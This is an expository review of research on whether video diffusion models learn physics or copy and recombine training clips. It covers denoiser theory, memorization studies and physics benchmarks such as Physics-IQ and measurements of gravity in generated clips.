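Kang and colleagues explain the order differently, by how much of the picture each attribute changes. Recolouring a ball changes nearly every pixel on it, while turning it into a square changes mainly the corners. A model that finds the training clip closest to the opening frames would then match colour before shape. They use pixels as an illustration; the relevant distance would be in the compressed version of the clip on which the model works.

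A test of this idea replaced the square with a ring. Turning a ring into a ball means filling its empty centre, which changes many more pixels than reshaping corners. With the ring, the model no longer always kept the colour. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. This supports the idea that the extent of the change matters, and it also shows that the ranking depends on which shapes are used.

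Counting pixels, however, gives the wrong answer for their contest between colour and size. A ball of radius 1.4 covers four times the area of a ball of radius 0.7. The model was trained on small red and large blue balls, then shown a small blue one. Recolouring that ball would change only its own pixels, while enlarging it would change three times as many. The closest training clip by pixel count is therefore the small red one, but the model kept the ball blue and enlarged it. Distances in the compressed representation may give a different result, but Kang and colleagues did not measure them and leave this to future work.

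The order might instead come from a quirk of the autoencoder, which could encode colour more prominently than shape. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing their autoencoder with the one from CogVideo, an openly available video generator, and retraining the diffusion part. Speed still took priority over shape in all 1,400 test cases, size still had a slight advantage over speed, and colour still took priority over speed. A quirk of one encoder is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But they do not report results from this test for colour against size or colour against shape, and two encoders built to compress ordinary video may share the same bias.

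A study of still images provides evidence that the data can change the order. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The models learned colour sooner when the red and blue contrasted more, and size sooner when the sizes differed more. Early in training, their attempts at small blue circles were biased toward one of the familiar classes, depending on the relative strength of the colour and size differences. With enough further training, the models drew small blue circles correctly.

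The difference in results is probably due mainly to the training data. Park and colleagues trained on three of the four combinations, so the data showed that colour and size can vary separately. Kang and colleagues trained on only two, in which each colour always came with the same size or shape. Their models might also have stopped copying with more training, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because they report that tripling the number of training steps in their basic motion tests had little effect.

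*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) further supports this explanation. In its tests of image generators, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more combinations from training, and rose with the size of the training set. The attribute contests used only two values for each attribute and withheld half of all combinations. They can show which attribute takes priority when the training data leave the choice open, but they provide little evidence about a generator that has seen red objects of many shapes.

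### Joining pieces, and scenes that pixels leave open

The models correctly combined events they had seen only separately, so they cannot have been copying whole clips. A copied clip would have left either the blue square or the red ball still when both should move. In the experiment that combined a collision with a bounce, the training clips showed only a red ball bouncing off the wall, yet the model correctly made a blue ball rebound at unchanged speed. A general rule about balls and walls would explain this, while copying could explain it only if the model took the bounce from one clip and the blue ball from another.

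The red ball sometimes vanished after a collision, which fits this kind of copying. Kang and colleagues think that in those cases the model was drawing on training clips without a red ball.

In some scenes, the outcome depends on a difference of less than a pixel, such as whether a ball fits through a gap or exactly where it sits above a block. Even a model with perfect physics could not reliably predict the outcome, so errors in these scenes are not evidence of copying or of a missing rule. Across different seeds, a good model would produce each outcome about as often as it occurs.

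Kang and colleagues conclude that visual information alone may be inadequate for accurate physics. They are right about scenes as finely balanced as these, although sharper images would make the outcome clear in many of them. Inadequate visual information does not explain the errors on rolling balls, because the frames showed the balls' speeds almost exactly.

### What "case-based" describes

The label comes from research on arithmetic in language models. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they withheld sums at random from training, the model got all of the withheld sums right. They also tried withholding a square of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, though every number still appeared in other training sums. The model then did well near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, where the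 training data had no similar sums.

Hu and colleagues call a model case-based if removing similar examples from training makes its answers much worse, and rule-based if its performance does not depend on which examples they remove. They say that "case-based" describes the model's behaviour, not a program that fetches stored cases from a database. The claim that a video model mimics the closest training example is stronger than the claim that it is case-based.

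Like Hu and colleagues, Kang and colleagues cut squares out of a two-dimensional training set, but their video models predicted collisions well inside the holes. By Hu and colleagues' test, the video models did not need close examples there, unlike the language models doing addition. The collision function was not simpler to learn, since addition is linear too. A more likely reason is that a slightly faster ball makes a slightly different picture, which helps a network interpolate. A language model writes its answer in symbols, and the symbols for 99 and 100 do not resemble each other. The video models still depended on their training data, because they failed beyond its outer edge.

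A pull toward familiar values does not prove copying either. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 ways of training networks to read attributes such as size and position from an image. When an attribute's value lay outside the training range, the networks tended to give an answer inside the range, closer to the training average. Their readings of the other attributes mostly stayed accurate. These networks output numbers, so their errors come from poor extrapolation rather than from reproducing a picture. A video model that slows a very fast ball to a familiar speed may be making the same kind of error.

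Li and colleagues interpret the copying in Kang and colleagues' tests as the form that such flattening takes in video. For the claim that a plain network flattens toward the training average, they cite *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, which their own design builds on. But under that paper's theorem on simple networks, predictions outside the training range soon follow a straight line, which may slope. A straight line with the right slope would be exactly correct for a ball that keeps its speed. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the video models failed, although those models are far more complicated and work on compressed pictures instead of positions.

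Flattening toward an average also fails to explain two experiments. In the gap experiment, the average training speed was 2.5, so averaging would have drawn middle speeds toward that value, but they went to the ends. With mirrored clips, the average velocity was zero, so a slow ball should have become slower, but some balls turned around. "Case-based" fairly describes these two results if it means that the model tends to generate motion like that in its training clips rather than continue the motion in the opening frames. For collisions inside a hole, "interpolation" is more accurate. Whether the models ever reproduce a particular training clip remains open, because Kang and colleagues inferred the matches from speeds, colours, sizes and shapes, and did not trace a generated clip back to an individual example.

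## Why removing noise can amount to copying examples

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could generate only its training clips. A short calculation shows why, and makes precise the idea that a model matches a new scene to similar old ones. Real networks don't reach this perfect solution, and what they do instead depends on their design, data and training time.

### The ideal denoiser

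Take a training set of $n$ compressed clips $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each a long list of numbers. At each training step the program picks a clip at random, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, and gives the network the result,

$$y = x_i + \sigma\varepsilon .$$

The network returns an estimate $f(y)$ of the clean clip, and training lowers the average squared distance $\|f(y)-x_i\|^2$.

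Many different clips could have produced the same noisy $y$. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those clips, each weighted by its probability given $y$. Because the program picks every clip equally often, Bayes' rule makes this probability proportional to the chance that noise turned $x_i$ into $y$. For Gaussian noise, that chance is proportional to $\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1, gives the ideal denoiser:

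$$f^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp\left(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

To generate a clip, the program starts from noise and moves toward $f^*(y)$ in small steps while lowering $\sigma$. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, justify these steps with an identity published by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961,

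$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{f^*(y)-y}{\sigma^2},$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy clips. The left side is the direction in which that density rises fastest, so a step toward the denoiser's estimate is a step toward more probable clips.

When $\sigma$ is large, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is a blurry average of the whole training set. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the weights become more sensitive to distance. If two clips lie at squared distances of 10 and 12 from $y$, the nearer one has 1.3 times the weight of the other at $\sigma=2$, but 55 times at $\sigma=0.5$. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the resulting feedback, in which a training example gains weight as the sample approaches it and so pulls the sample more strongly. By the end, a single example has all the weight, and the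 finished clip is a copy of it.

A larger training set does not remove the problem in practice. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the ideal solution always recreates training examples unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a short compressed clip has thousands of dimensions, so the number of examples needed is impractically large.

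### A ball between two familiar speeds

A generator that continues a video from its opening frames receives those frames without noise, so the ideal denoiser would give weight only to training clips with exactly the same opening. If the ball's speed never appeared in training, there are no such clips and the formula divides zero by zero. The network's output then depends on which openings it treats as similar, so predicting that output requires an additional assumption about similarity.

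Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it weights training clips by their similarity in speed, using the same Gaussian formula with a width of 0.7. The training clips show balls at 1.0 and 4.0, equally often, and the test clip opens with a ball at 2.0. The unnormalized weights are

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(2.0-1.0)^2}{2\times0.7^2}\right)\approx0.360,\qquad \exp\left(-\frac{(2.0-4.0)^2}{2\times0.7^2}\right)\approx0.017.$$

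Dividing each by their sum gives 0.955 for the slow clip and 0.045 for the fast one, so the weighted mean speed is about 1.13.

However, no finished clip would show a ball moving at 1.13. Averaging the two training clips produces a double image, with a strong ball at the slow ball's position and a faint one at the fast ball's position. As the noise falls, each seed ends at one clip or the other. About 95% of the generated balls move at 1.0 and the rest at 4.0, so none moves at the correct speed of 2.0. Similarity-weighted copying could also occasionally reverse a slow ball, as happened in one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, because it gives distant clips a small weight.

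The result depends heavily on the width. With a width of 2 instead of 0.7, the weights become 0.59 and 0.41 and the mean speed is 2.22, which is close to correct even though every clip still has the wrong speed. A test that averages over seeds could therefore make a copying model look nearly accurate.

Averaging over seeds also hides the difference between copying and smooth interpolation, because the copying model's mean speeds follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. The difference is visible in individual seeds. At an opening speed of 2.5, the copying model produces 1.0 for half the seeds and 4.0 for the other half, while the interpolating model produces a speed in between for every seed.

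### What keeps trained networks from copying

Image generators do produce new pictures, so trained networks must differ from the ideal denoiser. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how this difference depends on the number of training images. They trained pairs of U-Nets, an older type of denoising network that slides small filters across the image, on non-overlapping sets of celebrity faces. Both networks in a pair then generated faces from the same noise. When trained on up to 100 faces each, they reproduced faces from their own sets. With 1,000, their outputs resembled a training face but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble the images in either set.

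Copying cannot explain this agreement, because the two sets shared no faces. But agreement shows only that the result no longer depends on the particular examples, and the result may still be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks were biased towards wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image. This bias suits photographs, but on artificial images that needed a different description, the networks partly kept patterns that an ideal denoiser would have removed. Similarly, two video models trained on different clips could produce the same wrong speed. The bias may differ in video models, since *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found evidence of these wave-like patterns in U-Nets but not in diffusion transformers, the type that Kang and colleagues trained.

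Limited capacity is one reason networks don't simply copy their training examples. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, a network of a given size cannot represent the ideal denoiser once the training set is large enough, and learns a smoother function. With a smaller set it can copy, but only after long training. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. The networks produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, so doubling the set doubled the delay. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. The delay still grew with the size of the set when every step used all the training images, so repeated exposure to each image was not the cause.

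At that rate, a model with 30,000 training clips would start copying after 9 million steps, whereas Kang and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps. The comparison is rough, since their transformers were much larger than these U-Nets and learned from videos, but it suggests that training ended well before their models would have started copying clips literally. This is consistent with the models' accurate predictions for speeds between the training values.

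A single model can also copy in some places and generalize in others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from the expected number of training examples near a point $x$,

$$n\,p_{\text{in}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the probability that a random example falls within a set distance of $x$. For data with very many dimensions, they prove that a simplified version of the ideal denoiser interpolates where this number is large and collapses onto isolated examples where it is close to zero. Their experiments with small photographs showed the same pattern. The models copied isolated images more than images with many close neighbours, and this difference faded as the training set grew.

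This may reconcile the results on rolling balls. The training clips were dense between speeds of 1.0 and 1.25, so a model could interpolate there. There were no clips between 1.25 and 3.75, and adding more at the familiar speeds would not have filled that gap. However, Merger and Goldt studied which images a model generates, not how it continues a video from an unfamiliar opening, so their theorem doesn't directly predict what happens in the gap.

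*Local Coverage Governs Memorization* seems to conflict with *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), in which models copied common examples before rare ones. The second study used sequences from an artificial grammar, so "common" refers to how often the grammar's rules occur, not to distance between pictures. It recorded when each training example first appeared in the output. The models first learned the grammar well enough to generate valid new sequences, and started copying later. Signs of copying therefore don't prove that a model never learned the rule.

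### Recombining small pieces

Kamb and Ganguli explain new images by what each part of the network can take into account. In a network built from small filters, the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. They derived the best possible denoiser under this restriction. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but compares patches instead of whole images:

$$w(\varphi)\propto\exp\left(-\|y_{\text{patch}}-\varphi\|^2/2\sigma^2\right),$$

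where $\varphi$ runs over all training patches. (The original formula also shrinks the training patches as noise increases, all the way to zero at full noise.) Each part of the picture is drawn toward its own best match, and distant parts can end up copying different training images.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two images. A denoiser limited to patches of three by three pixels can generate an enormous number of black-and-white patterns in which the central pixel of every patch has that patch's majority colour. Kamb and Ganguli call such results patch mosaics.

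The theory predicts individual images, which makes it unusually easy to check. Given the same starting noise, its images closely matched those of trained networks without attention. For the best-matching network on each of four image sets, the median $r^2$ was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, each patch was less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image could become a leg without any information about how many legs were already there.

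A video model that combined patches in time as well as space could make similar mistakes. It might get each collision right but lose an object between collisions. This would fit the vanishing red balls in Kang and colleagues' tests, but Kamb and Ganguli did not test video. Their theory also works less well for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image, and video transformers rely on attention throughout. For one image network with attention, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, though the ideal denoiser did worse, at 0.48. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the local theory to models that work with discrete symbols, also leaves attention to future work.

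A transformer might still learn to work locally. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the images, not from the network's design. In most pictures, nearby pixels are more useful to a denoiser than distant ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* adds indirect support, since its combination of many local ideal denoisers consistently produced images similar to those from trained networks.

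Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, object that the data and locality are not enough to explain what a model generates. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard design produced fairly realistic new faces. Adding a layer, which widened the area of the input used to compute each pixel, led mostly to copies, and removing one led to badly distorted faces. Another version kept the standard area but had fewer internal channels, and it produced blurred faces. Since the data were identical throughout, these differences show that design matters, and that the size of this area is not the only part of the design that matters. A theory of small image networks therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a video transformer.

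Networks can also interpolate between whole examples. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reviews evidence that when a network learns a smoothed version of the ideal pull toward its training data, it generates samples between clusters of examples. In the example with two speeds, smoothing would make the switch at 2.5 more gradual and allow some balls to move at intermediate speeds. Nothing in the smoothing represents constant velocity, so whether those speeds were correct would depend on its shape.

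### How often video generators copy

Two studies looked for literal copies in generated video. In *Frame by Familiar Frame*, Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024) used a program built to detect copied images, which turns each frame into a list of features. They compared the combined features of a generated clip with those of every training clip, on a scale where an exact copy scores 1. On UCF-101, a collection of short clips of human actions, cropped copies scored 0.90 and unrelated clips scored 0.08.

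Four generators trained on UCF-101 scored between 0.59 and 0.74, but for three of them Rahman and colleagues had only the samples on the developers' websites, which may not be typical. They got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained the fourth type of model on random subsets of UCF-101. Its score fell from 0.95 with 100 clips to 0.83 with 1,000. An image generator could produce new pictures after training on 1,000 single frames, while a video generator needed more than 1,000 clips to produce comparably new videos.

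Models trained on WebVid-10M, a set of about 10 million captioned clips, scored only 0.22 to 0.39. Most of these models started from an image generator and learned motion afterwards. In a test on UCF-101, a model trained from scratch scored 0.74, while one that added motion layers to a pretrained model and trained only those layers scored 0.30.

To test whether a model had memorized motion, Rahman and colleagues gave it the first frame of a training clip, then altered versions of that frame. They measured quality by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a statistical distance between generated and real clips, where lower is better. FVD was 668 for original UCF-101 frames and between 806 and 942 for altered ones, and they concluded that the model had memorized the motion. Flipped frames gave the worst result, which suggests memorization because a mirrored scene obeys the same physics. But Chen, Liu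 and colleagues (2024) rightly object in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* that visual quality can change for reasons unrelated to motion.

Chen and colleagues counted a clip as copied content if any of its frames closely matched any training frame. To detect copied motion, they computed optical flow, the direction and speed at which each point in the picture moves, and looked for three consecutive steps that closely matched those in a training clip. They excluded still scenes and simple camera pans. Both measures agreed well with human judgments. The researchers prompted the text-driven models with the captions of the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, while RaMViD, trained on UCF-101, generated clips without a prompt.

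| Model | Clips with copied content | Clips with copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.93% | 22.68% |
| RaMViD | 45.00% | 23.75% |

These rates show that literal copying happens, but ordinary prompts would trigger it less often, because Chen and colleagues chose captions likely to cause it. The rates may also leave out copies of private training videos, which nobody outside the companies can check. ModelScope also copied still images. When it was given prompts known to trigger copying in image generators, 15.40% of its clips contained a near copy of a picture from the data used to train Stable Diffusion, the image model it was built on.

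All four text-driven models matched training motion more often than training content. This could mean that they recombine examples by putting a remembered movement into a new scene. However, the two measures have different thresholds, and a correct prediction can also match a training clip. Two planes crossing the frame at a similar angle will have similar optical flow even if a physics engine generated one of them. Matching motion is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a matching face or background.

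A prompt can make copying more likely through guidance, a standard technique for making the output follow the text. At every step the program predicts the clean result once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out what happens in image generators when a model has fitted a training image and its caption very closely. At the first step, the prediction with the prompt is already close to the training image $x^*$, while the prediction without it is close to the average image $\mu$. Guidance of strength $g$ combines them into roughly

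$$\mu+g(x^*-\mu),$$

which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the training image from the average. The result feeds into the next step, so even the prediction made without the prompt begins to shift. If both predictions end close to $x^*$, so does the finished image, whatever the seed. The proof assumes ideal predictions, so it explains how a memorized example comes out, not why the model memorized it.

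Chen and colleagues also found, in video, that the difference between the two predictions was unusually large for prompts that led to copies. Averaged over all 50 steps, this difference separated copied from uncopied content with a score (AUC) of 0.978 and copied from uncopied motion with a score of 0.933, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The precedent in arithmetic

Copying an example exactly is one case of a broader dependence on similar examples, which Hu and colleagues studied in language models. They withheld a large block of sums from GPT-2's training, and the model failed in the middle of the block. When they shrank the block to about 10 numbers on each side, it got every sum right. The failures in larger blocks also appeared with addition in base 9, a linear formula and word problems about chickens and rabbits, and in the larger models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

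When Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out each addition digit by digit, the single hole in the middle broke up into triangles. With a block 20 numbers wide, the model could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. It had learned to recombine familiar steps, but the second sum requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that never appeared in training.

Hu and colleagues point out that people who add by rule also rely on memory, since they have to know that 2 + 7 is 9. They call a model rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts, small enough for an ordinary training set to cover. Column addition meets this definition, but recombining patches of moving balls does not if every speed needs its own patch, because no training set contains every speed. A model that learned to repeat a ball's last displacement, whatever its size, would need only that one operation.

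Earlier researchers reported that small transformers learn an algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks represent numbers as angles and combine them, a skill that emerges long after they have memorized the training sums. Hu and colleagues repeated this kind of training with some sums withheld. Accuracy on the withheld sums rose late in training but stayed well below accuracy on the training sums. Apparently, a network can develop a systematic method and still depend on which examples it was trained on.

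Explicit instruction worked better. Hu and colleagues gave the models a short program for addition and trained them to quote and carry out each line. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama 2 reached 91.1% accuracy on nine-digit sums, and GPT-3.5 exceeded 95% on twelve-digit sums after only 100 training examples. These models are old, so their failures are weak evidence of what language models can do in 2026. But the experiment shows that the same network can rely on similar training examples under one kind of training and follow a rule far beyond its examples under another. Ordinary video training contains no equivalent of the written program.

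### Four hypotheses

A model's error at a single unfamiliar speed is often not enough to identify what it does. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, write out two ways in which a generator could go wrong beyond its familiar range. If $\theta$ is the correct value and $\hat\theta$ the generated one, then

$$\hat\theta=\min(\theta,\theta_{\text{edge}})\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat\theta=\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta_0 .$$

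In the first case, the model stops at the largest familiar value, $\theta_{\text{edge}}$. In the second, its output shifts part of the way from the correct value toward a default, $\theta_0$. Suppose the training speeds end at 4, the default is 2.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A ball that should move at 6 moves at 4 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, which would be hard to tell apart. But at a correct speed of 10, the results are 4 and 6.25. Khanbayov and Kurban also allow for a third possibility, in which the seed fixes the value regardless of the one requested. Similarity-weighted copying differs because the opening speed still changes how often each familiar speed appears.

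The table compares four hypotheses for a ball that should keep its speed. "Gap" means the ball starts at a speed of 2.0 after the model has trained only on 1.0 and 4.0, and "beyond" means it starts at 6 after training on speeds from 1 to 4. A real model may match different hypotheses in different scenes.

| Hypothesis | Gap | Beyond | New combination of familiar parts | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
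| Literal copying | 1.0 in most clips, 4.0 in a few | 4 | Replays a whole training clip, so some objects or events are wrong | Jump between exact training examples |
| Local recombination | 1.0 or 4.0, possibly with an appearance from another clip | Near 4, since no training piece moves faster | Correct if every local interaction is familiar; objects may vanish or change between pieces | May join different pieces |
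| Smooth interpolation | A value between 1.0 and 4.0, not necessarily 2.0 | Depends on the network: may level off near 4 or follow a trend | Often correct if the parts varied independently in training | Give nearly the same speed |
| General rule | 2.0 | 6 | Correct | Give the same speed |

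## Physics in clips from large pretrained models

A tester can distinguish the four hypotheses only by knowing which speeds a model has already seen, and the companies behind Sora, Veo and Seedance do not publish their training videos. When one of these models makes a ball fall too slowly, it may have copied a slow-motion clip, blended several clips, or produced a speed that occurs in none of them, and the tester cannot tell which from the clip. Correct clips are ambiguous too, because the training videos may include the same experiment.

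Sometimes a model's output hints that it is imitating its training examples. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes giving Google's Lumiere model a clip of one ball hitting another on a red pool table. The table turned green as soon as Lumiere began to generate. Most pool tables are green, so the model probably shifted toward the common colour, though this is a guess about its training data. A similar shift toward a common speed would be harder to spot.

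### Comparing clips with filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 66 staged scenes involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In another, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. The team filmed every scene twice from three fixed angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A model receives either the first three seconds of a clip or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the remaining five seconds. Most models also receive a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome.

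A program then marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames, in both the real and the generated clip. The simplest measure asks whether movement happened in the right places. If $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$ are the areas where anything moved at any time, it is their overlap divided by their combined area,

$$\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}.$$

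A second measure also requires the movement to happen at the right time, a third accounts for how much movement there was, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the team scaled the combined score to give a second real take a score of 100.

The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several opening frames. Lumiere scored 23.0, Runway Gen 3 22.8, Stable Video Diffusion 14.8, Pika 1.0 13.0 and the first Sora 10.0. VideoPoet and Lumiere did worse when given only one frame, scoring 20.3 and 19.0. A single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, so part of the shortfall in single-frame tests comes from missing information rather than a poor grasp of physics.

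Sora's score was also low because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut changes nearly every pixel regardless of the physics. Motamed and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a version that kept the camera still to score much higher. Other failures were clearly physical. When a burning match was about to enter a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear and had the match light it, although each frame looked realistic.

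To measure realism separately, the team showed a real and a generated clip of each scene to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can process video, and asked which was generated. Sora's clips were the most convincing, although Sora had the lowest physics score. Gemini picked out the generated clip 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 74.8% for Runway Gen 3 and 86.9% for Lumiere with several frames.

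Motamed and colleagues conclude that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism", but their data establish only that a model can look very realistic and still predict badly. Across the eight model versions, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46 (p = 0.249). With so few models, a 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Much of the negative trend also depends on Sora, whose camera cuts lowered its score.

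### Newer scores, and a model that changed

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 clips the benchmark uses for scoring and found unclear or incorrect prompts for 69 of them. In 59 clips, the program had counted movement unrelated to the experiment, such as the turning of the apparatus. The team rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and scored each clip separately.

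On the corrected benchmark, the scores were 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video, 33.4 for HunyuanVideo 1.5, 32.2 for Wan 2.2, 29.1 for Cosmos 3 Nano, 26.5 for Sora 2 and 25.3 for P-Video. The corrections moved Wan 2.2 from first place to third, so small differences in these rankings mean little. There has been some progress since the first study, in which the best single-frame model scored 22.8. With the original prompts and scoring, Wan 2.2 reached 35.4 from a single frame. The highest score Rädsch and colleagues knew of on the original benchmark was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate world model to guide the generator.

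Commercial models are also hard to test because their scores can change after release. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, 13.5 in December, and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. The better prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so some of the drop probably has more to do with the camera than with physics. OpenAI may have changed the model or the way it handles prompts, and outsiders can't tell which. A published score therefore describes the product only as it was on the test date.

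### Judges, equations and combined laws

Physics-IQ penalises any continuation that differs from the filmed one, even if it is physically possible. VideoPhy-2 and Morpheus avoid this problem. VideoPhy-2 uses human and automated raters to judge whether a clip obeys everyday physics. Morpheus, as Rädsch and colleagues describe it, tracks objects and checks their paths against equations of motion and conserved quantities such as energy. It can test a pendulum but not a splash, because a splash has no single path to track.

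Automated raters are convenient but still unreliable. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models that take video as input could tell if a clip obeyed a given physical law. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about two-thirds of the time. The others scored between 50% and 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Apple-π* (2026) tests whether generators can handle several physical laws in one scene. Its 400 cases include single-law scenes, such as a free fall or a collision, and scenes that combine laws, such as a slope that launches an object. Labels in the first frame give masses, speeds and angles. Each model has to reproduce the labels, pick out the objects, choose and write the right formula, show where the objects will be at a given time, and finally generate the whole motion. The best video generator, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1.

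*Apple-π* reports that models have trouble carrying the result of one physical law into the next. Wan 2.2's scores fit this, with 0.200 on combined scenes and between 0.245 and 0.344 on the three groups of single-law scenes. But combined scenes are not always harder by this measure. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored higher on combined scenes (0.183) than on gravity alone (0.128), as did VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan (0.387 against 0.347).

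The overall score also combines very different abilities. VBVR-Wan2.2 averaged 0.373, but it scored 0.923 for reproducing the labels, 0.001 for writing the formula and 0.201 for generating the motion. A generator may have learned a rule even if it can't write the formula, just as a child can catch a ball without being able to write one. The motion score is the relevant one here, and it is much lower than the average.

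### Objects that fall too slowly

Measuring one physical quantity in a clip gives a more specific result than an overall score. If a ball starts from rest at height $h$ and lands after a time $t$, then $h=\tfrac12 gt^2$, so the gravity in the clip is

$$g_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2h}{t^2}.$$

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, applied this formula to 75 drops from heights of 0.5 to 4 metres. They rendered the first frame of each drop with 3D software, so they knew the height, and had each model continue the clip from that frame with four different seeds. They used sports balls, which should be common in training videos. A tracking program recorded when each ball reached the ground.

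Real gravity is 9.81 m/s². The averages for all six models were between 1.51 and 2.27, closer to the Moon's 1.6.

| Model | Mean gravity (m/s²) | Median gravity (m/s²) | Range after correcting for average slowness (m/s²) | Average lag of the higher ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.40 to 69.96 | −2.77 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.81 to 76.04 | 4.03 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.55 to 104.64 | – |
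| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.26 to 29.11 | 6.71 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.76 to 49.15 | −4.22 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 1.75 to 321.30 | 2.22 |

These low values alone do not prove that the models get gravity wrong, because a generated clip has no known scale for distance or time. The ball may be larger and farther away than the tester intended, or the clip may show physically correct motion slowed down. Specifying the height, the size of the ball and the camera distance in the prompt did not help. The average rose slightly for Wan 5B, to 2.06, but fell for Veo 3, to 1.63.

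If a model slowed all its clips by the same factor, a single correction should fix them. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used 30 of the drops to calculate each model's average slowdown, a factor of 2.1 to 2.8, and sped up the other 45 by that amount. Average gravity was then near or above 9.81 m/s², but individual clips still varied widely (fourth column of the table). Giving each scene its own correction factor, averaged over seeds, made little difference, so the timing varied even between clips that started from the same picture.

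It is still possible that each clip has its own consistent slow-motion speed. Two balls in the same clip can test this. If they start together from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2}=\frac{\tfrac12 g t_1^2}{\tfrac12 g t_2^2}=\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2}.$$

A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre, whether the clip shows Earth, the Moon or slow motion. The ratio doesn't depend on $g$, and a wrong scale or frame rate doesn't change it, because the error affects both drops by the same factor. In 50 drops of two identical balls, all the models departed from this ratio.

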